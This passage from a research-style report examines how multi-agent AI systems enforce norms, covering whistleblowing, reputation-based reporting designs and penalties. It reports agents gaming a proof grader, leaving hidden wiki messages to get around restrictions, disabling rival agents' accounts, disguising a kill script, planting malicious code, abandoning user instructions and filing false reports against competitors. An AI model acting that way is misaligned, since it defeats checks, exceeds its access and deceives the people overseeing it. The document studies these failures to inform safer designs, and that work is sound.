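That makes them much easier to defend than an agent that contacts the police or the press about its own user. Slavkovik and colleagues treat even a smart speaker that records plans for a terrorist attack as an unclear case, because people expect privacy at home. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists "coaching whistleblowers" among four alignment failures in leading models. A developer can share these concerns about whistleblowing and still want agents to tell their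 own principals when a peer is cheating.

### Did open channels help?

Paglieri and colleagues argue that the communication channels that spread the cheat also made resistance possible. According to The Next Web's summary of the argument, cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating.

The first half is only partly convincing. Prover-theta found the flaw by itself and could have kept claiming problems without a library. But the agents that copied the trick learned it from library files, so without the library there would probably have been fewer cheats and a slower sweep. The second half is right about the agents, since prover-beta could audit the proofs only because it could see them. But the audit stopped nothing in this run, so openness did real harm, while its benefit was mostly potential.

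The argument also treats several channels as one. The library caused most of the damage because it published each accepted file automatically, whereas the board and private messages carried much of the protest. An organiser could leave the board open but hold files back from the library until they pass a stricter check. Vaid similarly recommends withholding the "accepted" label until the code passes hidden tests. Running the same swarm with library publication delayed and the board open would show how much of the spread depended on each.

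A better argument for official channels is that agents without them may build their own, and an organiser can at least read a message board it set up. Clark describes about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to leave messages, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions.

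According to tbreak, Paglieri and colleagues contrast their swarm with cases like these, in which agents used hidden channels and there was little dissent. But the agents on OpenAI's improvised message board could also see one another's plans, so openness alone may not explain the dissent in DeepMind's swarm. OpenAI's agents also ran on different models from DeepMind's and had no obvious person to tell, and either difference might explain why DeepMind's agents protested more.

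### The library as a commons

Paglieri and colleagues argue that patching the grader is not enough, because agents are fast and persistent and will look for the next flaw. They call the whistleblowers' defeat "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". Drawing on Ostrom's work on shared resources, they want swarms to have graduated sanctions, ways to settle disputes and a say in their own rules.

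Much as Ostrom's theory would predict, Prover-mu stopped following the rule when it saw others break it unpunished. The swarm had plenty of volunteer monitors, but they had no way to act on what they found.

The comparison to a shared pasture fits the pool of problems better than the library. The pool could run out, as a pasture can, because each false proof left fewer problems for everyone else. Reading a library file doesn't use it up, so the danger there was pollution. The organisers also chose the rule that a problem would disappear at the first accepted claim. Unlike villagers, who can't change how fast grass grows, they could easily have changed that rule, and doing so might have removed more of the temptation to cheat than any fine.

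How much a swarm needs its own institutions depends partly on how good its grader can be. In formal mathematics, a stricter check could probably fix this flaw permanently. No program can settle in the same way whether Calloway is a safe client, so the case for letting agents challenge one another's work is much stronger there.

Other work supports the emphasis on enforcement. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) cites simulated markets in which enforced rules cut severe collusion between agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a ban written into the prompt made no reliable difference. DeepMind also banned cheating only through a sentence in a prompt.

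### When a flag takes effect

*Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an objection had an automatic effect. The 600 participants delegated the reporting of die rolls to a human or to one of three language models. Each participant told the agent how far to put profit ahead of accuracy, and dishonest reports could cost a charity money. Participants made more unethical requests of AI agents than of human agents, and the harm to the charity was greater with AI agents.

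Another 300 people saw such instructions and could pay some of their own money to flag one. A flag cancelled the gain of the person who gave the instruction and passed it to the charity. Observers flagged more unethical requests more often, whether the requests were addressed to a human or an AI. When Purcell and colleagues combined these choices with the agents' behaviour, flagging fully offset the extra harm from delegating to AI.

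The observers had several advantages over prover-beta. They could read the unethical instruction itself, their flags took effect without anyone having to answer a complaint, and they faced no retaliation. The experiment suggests that a fair number of people will accept a loss to object when the objection works. Its observers were human and were judging other humans' instructions, so it doesn't show whether AI agents would accept a loss to flag a peer.

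Reporting may also disadvantage the agent that does it, depending on how its developer rewards it. DeepMind's agents earned credit individually, so a whistleblower lost mainly time by exposing a false proof. Developers often train a team on one shared reward instead, so a report that stops a task deprives every agent, including the reporter, of the reward for that task. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) shows how such a team can learn not to report and then fail to unlearn this behavior.

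In their model, each unsafe task has $k$ witnesses, and a report from any one of them stops it. The tasks are worth $B$ in total to the team, and if every agent stays silent, the expected fines and other costs come to $D$. If each agent independently stays silent with the same probability $p$, the team's expected reward is

$$J(p) = Bp^k - Dp$$

With $B=1$, $D=1.5$ and $k=4$, a team that always reports gets 0 and one that never reports gets −0.5, so the fines make reporting the better policy. But if each agent in a silent team starts reporting 10% of the time, the team gets about −0.69, because it loses more from stopped tasks than it saves in fines. Training that moves in small steps towards higher reward will therefore push the team back to never reporting. The team learns to report only if its agents already do so more than about 28% of the time.

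Casheekar and Tangirala also trained small neural networks in games of this kind. When all the agents shared one network and acted independently, none of 48 teams learned to report nearly all unsafe tasks while still completing the legitimate ones, but all 48 did when a single random draw chose the same action for every agent. These networks are far simpler than language models, but the result is a reason not to assume the protests in DeepMind's swarm would continue. Later training on a team reward could end them, and fines added afterwards might not bring them back.

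### Other runs of the swarm

tbreak reports that agents also divided into cheats, converts and whistleblowers in independent runs. The division was therefore not a chance result of one run, although the exact percentages may have been.

DeepMind has since tested the institutional remedy in a follow-up paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December and described in EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026). The paper covers more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions, again with 100 agents and 71 conjectures, but mostly with newer Gemini 4 models. Without tools for governing themselves, 44% to 50% of the agents' proofs were false, much like the 48% in the first run. With the tools, the agents retracted every false proof, expelled every offender and sanctioned no honest agents, although nobody had specifically told them to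 monitor one another.

This is good evidence that the first swarm's whistleblowers failed because they lacked such tools. The tools had a weakness, though, because a dishonest coalition of about half the agents could take over the juries that decided on sanctions and use them to remove honest agents. A false proof is also unusually easy to judge, since any juror can recheck it. The altered Calloway due dates would be harder to judge, because a jury could not learn from the change log whether the sales manager had agreed.

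## Punishing unsafe agents without rewarding false accusers

The juries in DeepMind's follow-up failed when about half the agents conspired to turn them against honest members. Simpler systems can fail without a conspiracy, because an agent gains from a competitor's removal even if the competitor broke no rule. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested how often agents exploit this incentive and which designs resist it.

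### Reporting a rival

Ye and Steinhardt built three simulated settings, each lasting 15 rounds. In one, 16 to 64 agents advertise products, and 64 simulated users each vote for the post they like best. In another, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and five simulated users pick the better answer. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fish in one lake, where the stock collapses if they take too much. The written norms come from Meta's advertising rules, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries.

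Any agent can report any other and must give a reason. In the simplest version, nobody judges the report, and the system removes the accused agent, which earns nothing for the rest of the run. The other agents learn which agent was removed, but not who reported it.

Half the agents in each run were bad actors. Some ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, which tends to make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Others had instructions that ranged from winning at all costs to using reports to get rid of rivals.

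The bad training data had nothing to do with reporting, but in the advertising and chatbot settings, reports from agents trained on it were much more likely to be false than reports from good agents. One agent noted that another's product competed with its own and added that "it's always good to eliminate competition". The system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

In the fishery, the same badly trained agents mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt take this as a sign that the agents reported strategically, because a greedy fisher takes fish from everybody, whereas an advertiser gains from the loss of any rival, honest or not. But agents instructed to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

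Some of the reports counted as false may have been right, because the model that labelled violations missed 20% to 24% of the agents that a more expensive judge identified as rule-breakers. The chatbot agents were also asked, in a single sentence, to think about their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent deserved a report, which could encourage an agent to connect the two. But the good agents were given the same sentence and misused reports much less.

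### Making false reports costly

Ye and Steinhardt then kept the reports and the penalty but changed when one leads to the other. In *Checked*, a very small language model reads the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's reason, and the system removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation. The reporter faces no penalty for a rejected report, so it can try again in the next round. In *Backfire*, the system removes the reporter if the check rejects its report. This discourages floods of accusations, but an honest agent that makes one mistake is removed just as a habitual liar would be.

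*RepVote* gives each agent a reputation $\rho$ as a reporter, based on its $v$ valid and $f$ false reports so far:

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+f}$$

A new agent starts with a reputation of two thirds. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score, and runs a check once that score reaches two thirds. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, while an agent with a bad record needs others to report the same target. The system never removes an agent for making a false report.

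An agent can still repair its reputation under RepVote by filing two valid reports for each false one. *EscRepVote* closes this loophole by making each false report more expensive than the last:

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+3(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

An agent now needs six valid reports to make up for its first false one. It needs ninety to make up for five false ones, compared with ten under RepVote.

The table shows how well each design separated rule-breakers from compliant agents. Higher scores are better, and random removal would score 1. The first figure in each cell is for agents with bad training, and the second is for agents explicitly instructed to abuse reports.

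| Design | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1.33, 0.91 | 1.10, 0.74 | 3.14, 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89, 1.34 | 1.89, 1.36 | 3.76, 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95, 3.00 | 0.72, 6.83 | 4.23, 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30, 1.63 | 1.41, 1.62 | 7.65, 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76, 1.94 | 2.39, 1.83 | 4.47, 2.23 |

Backfire worked best against the most blatant abusers, because they filed so many false reports that they got themselves removed. Against the badly trained chatbots it did worse than chance, because it also removed good agents for honest mistakes and for the checker's errors. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad actor that Ye and Steinhardt tried, and it usually needed less checking than Checked. A designer who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect should probably choose EscRepVote.

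EscRepVote scored 2.76 in advertising with eight runs per setting, but 3.40 in a separate test with four runs per setting and the same penalty for false reports. Gaps of half a point may therefore be noise, and EscRepVote's advantage may be smaller or larger than these scores suggest. The simulations also had a fixed set of agents. On an open platform, an agent with a ruined reputation could return under a new name and start again with a reputation of two thirds.

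### When most accusations are wrong

Half the agents in these simulations were bad, but unsafe agents should be much rarer in most working systems. When they are rare, most of an accuser's accusations can be false even if it seems reliable.

In an invented example, 2 agents in a group of 100 are unsafe. An honest accuser accuses 90% of the unsafe agents and 5% of the safe ones. On average it accuses 1.8 unsafe agents and 4.9 safe ones, so about 73% of its accusations are wrong. If 50 of the 100 agents were unsafe, only about 5% of its accusations would be wrong.

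With 2 unsafe agents, the accuser names about 2.7 safe agents for every unsafe one. An automatic penalty is therefore worthwhile only if penalizing an unsafe agent prevents more than about 2.7 times as much harm as penalizing a safe one causes. The table shows this comparison for four responses.

| Response | If the accused is safe | If the accused is unsafe | After one accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
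| Warning | It loses a little time | It may carry on | Usually reasonable |
| Loss of one kind of access | Some of its work waits | It can do no more harm by that route | Reasonable if somebody can quickly restore access |
| Exclusion | Its owner loses all its work | It can do no more harm in the group | Rarely justified |
| Referral to a human | A human spends time on it | It may carry on until the human decides | Reasonable while the human can keep up |

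Referring accusations to a human is the best way to correct wrong ones, but the human has limited time. At fifteen minutes each, the 6.7 accusations take 100 minutes. A company with 10,000 agents and the same rates would need about 168 hours, most of it spent on safe agents. It is sensible to suspend only the access in question and ask a human to decide about the rest. Under a rule set by the controller, the ledger could stop the scheduling agent from editing due dates while the agent continues to book jobs.

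A second accusation helps a lot if it is independent. If another accuser of the same accuracy also names the agent, the chance that both are wrong falls to about 13%. But if the second accuser is a copy that repeats 95% of the first one's correct accusations and 80% of its false ones, about 70% of their joint accusations are still wrong. An agent that only passes a claim on adds no evidence, as when Ash emailed a false accusation to all its contacts.

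Even a warning can do damage if it is false. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports tests in which agents falsely accused of doing poor work damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to confess and then make the harmful change, while stronger ones often made it even after finding evidence that their work was right. A rule requiring evidence reduced false confessions. An accuser should therefore describe what it saw and ask for an explanation, without demanding a repair. An agent's confession is also weak evidence that the accusation was true.

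### Whether penalties deter

Small fines worked in Ostrom's villages, but penalties may not deter AI agents. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. These figures mostly describe a single agent, but the paper's explanation could apply to others: an agent acts on its prompt, so a sanction that doesn't change the prompt may not change how the agent behaves.

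Punishment can also backfire on a whole group. Economists often study it with a game in which players contribute to a shared pot and can pay to fine one another. Fines raise contributions in human groups, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that fines lowered contributions in four of the nine models it could compare. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that some models showed an antisocial pattern of punishment like that in some human societies, where people fine generous players. A larger model in the same study mostly fined players who gave little. Calling the fine a "fee" or "points" made no real difference, so the word "punishment" was not the cause.

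These results favour penalties that limit damage even if the agent learns nothing from them. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, sets out escalating penalties, from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to bans. They are meant to contain the agents that they can't deter, for instance by slowing a harmful agent with a rate limit. A broken agent can go into quarantine for repair, but after a limited time it faces the ordinary penalties.

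Exclusion can also stop short of a ban. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests keeping a suspect agent running in a probationary pool, with fewer partners and closer scrutiny. This loses less work than a ban if the suspicion is wrong, but whoever runs the pool has to make sure the other agents in it are not easy victims.

### Three agents in one codebase

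The main evidence against letting agents punish on their own comes from an experiment by Anthropic. Three copies of a Claude model each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic did 120 runs for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

The agents' work conflicted, and every model quickly assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. Agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rivals' programs. Some planted malicious code that seemed to belong to another agent. One agent running on Opus 4.8 gave its kill script a harmless name so it would look like "a system health monitor".

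The experiment doesn't test punishment directly, because nobody had asked these agents to enforce a rule. But excluding an agent in practice means disabling its account, and the agents did this to colleagues that were only following their own instructions. If the finance agent locked the scheduling agent out of the ledger, the scheduling agent might likewise interpret the lockout as sabotage and look for a way around it.

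Newer models resolved the conflict more often. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a background program it had disguised.

The 98% is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before negotiating, and an agent without access is poorly placed to refuse terms. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The contest ended the fighting, but the agents settled a question that the people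 who gave the conflicting instructions should have decided.

Training agents to stand up to hostile peers could worsen such conflicts. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed these behaviours to this training together with some business-specific training, and they disappeared when it left both out.

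### Violations that deserve no penalty

An agent can break a rule for a good reason. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (Singh and Singh, 2023) discusses a 1910 Vermont court case in which a man named Ploof tied his family's boat to a private dock during a storm. The dock owner's employee untied it, which wrecked the boat and injured the family. The court decided that necessity justified using the dock, so Ploof was not a trespasser and the employee was wrong to untie the boat.

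Singh and Singh argue that the sanction should depend on whether the violation was legitimate. An agent might have broken a norm to serve the interests or values of the person it represents, to serve the public, or to protest against the norm itself. They test such reasons in three ways, adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. If a driverless car crosses to the wrong side of the road and explains that it was avoiding a collision, the tests are whether a collision was really imminent, whether the car believed that it was, and whether it was wise to risk a head-on crash to avoid it.

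It is hard to tell what a language model believed when it acted, because it can write a plausible justification for almost anything afterward. What it wrote before acting is better evidence, though still not conclusive, and records it could not edit are better still.

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure. The system first establishes whether a norm applied and whether the agent broke it. It then checks the agent's reason against the evidence and assigns the case to a category. The table applies the paper's categories to invented explanations for the altered Calloway due dates.

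| Category | What the scheduling agent might have done | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | It opened the wrong client's file | Explain the rule and reduce or drop the penalty |
| Direct violation | It moved the dates to unblock a booking and hoped nobody would notice | Penalise it and improve the monitoring |
| Justified exception | A software fault was about to send Calloway to debt collectors, and nobody answered | Record the violation but waive the penalty |
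| Civil disobedience | It announced the change as a protest against unfair payment terms and accepted the consequences | Penalise it and review the terms |
| Trolling | It changed the dates to show that it could, and gave no reason | Penalise it and ignore it when reviewing the rule |

Recording a waived violation is better than ignoring it, because if the same fault produces ten exceptions in a month, the controller can see that the ledger needs fixing.

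The procedure treats a case as a direct violation whenever it can't confirm that another category applies. This stops agents from avoiding penalties with false excuses, but it also punishes an agent that had a good reason and can't prove it. Slavkovik and colleagues assume for now that the institution makes no mistakes, and leave a right of appeal to later work. That right is essential when 73% of accusations are wrong, as in the example above. Their analysis includes no experiment, so nobody knows how accurately a system could sort real cases.

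### Punishing those who don't punish

Some of Ostrom's villages rewarded members for catching rule-breakers. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a penalty instead, a *metanorm* under which the group also punishes members who fail to punish rule-breakers. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) explains that a metanorm treats failing to punish as a defection against the community.

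In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) ran Axelrod's game with groups of seven GPT-4 agents. An agent could gain about 30 points by cheating on a test, and any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. A cheater punished by even one agent therefore lost more than it had gained.

Some groups had instructions to be both bold and vengeful. In two of their ten trials, almost every agent cheated, and the group punished the agents that punished cheating because it saw them as disrupting order. In two other trials, a cheater retaliated against an honest agent that had punished a fellow cheater. Horiguchi and colleagues reasonably present this as a metanorm emerging from conversation, but it shows that a group can use a metanorm to protect cheating as well as to prevent it. The agents ran on GPT-4, an old model, so current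 agents may behave differently.

A duty to punish would also produce more false accusations. If the accuser in the group of 100 faced a penalty for every unsafe agent it missed, it would probably accuse on weaker evidence. If it then caught 99% of the unsafe agents but wrongly accused 20% of the safe ones, 91% of its accusations would be wrong.

Agents don't seem to favour such duties when they write their own rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about a constitution in 30 runs and never proposed that an agent should pay to punish a peer. The penalties they did propose were always for the system or an overseer to apply.

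Requiring agents to review each other would be safer than requiring them to punish each other. Ye and Steinhardt suggest, but have not tested, that every few rounds each agent be required to review another chosen at random. An agent then couldn't choose to investigate a rival, and it couldn't assume that somebody else was already looking, as many of the doctors had. The reviewer must be free to report that it found nothing wrong, because otherwise it would have to accuse even an agent that had behaved safely.

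### Rewards built into the experiment

In most of these experiments, the researchers set the agents' payoffs. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) objects that the results then follow largely from those payoffs. Horiguchi and colleagues' agents, for example, punished one another in a game with set payoffs for punishment. This shows that language models can sustain a norm when given an incentive, but not which norms they would enforce without one. In deployment, a purchasing agent might have to "get a good deal" while also being helpful to the supplier's agent, with no set payoff for either.

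This objection only slightly weakens Ye and Steinhardt's main result. They asked whether a reporting system still works when agents gain from a rival's removal, and many commercial agents will be in that position. The objection is more serious for the idea that good agents will police a group by themselves, because the instructions in those simulations made every agent responsible for reporting violations. By contrast, Anthropic's three programmers sabotaged one another with no points at stake, only conflicting instructions, and DeepMind's mathematics agents protested against cheating although they earned no credit for doing so.

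Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied agents outside the laboratory, using 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found that posts containing instructions drew more warnings than other posts did. But they classified posts and comments by keyword, so any post with a word such as "use" or "should" counted as an instruction. They also could not tell whether any agent had followed an instruction or heeded a warning.

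*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed about 148,000 agents on the same site while automated posts for trading a digital token flooded it. Of 886 posts that discussed the flood in communities devoted to other subjects, 305 were complaints, some from communities that the flood had not reached. Agents will evidently object to a nuisance when no experimenter rewards them for it, but here they only complained, and complaining about spam carries very little risk.

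Anagnou and Salge propose a more direct test, in which researchers take away the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and see whether the behaviour continues, perhaps by replaying the logs of a real system. If it stops, the agents had been enforcing a norm. Anagnou and Salge also warn that an agent may apologise and promise to change without doing anything differently, so the test has to measure actions. For the same reason, the controller should check next month's change log before restoring the scheduling agent's access to the due dates.
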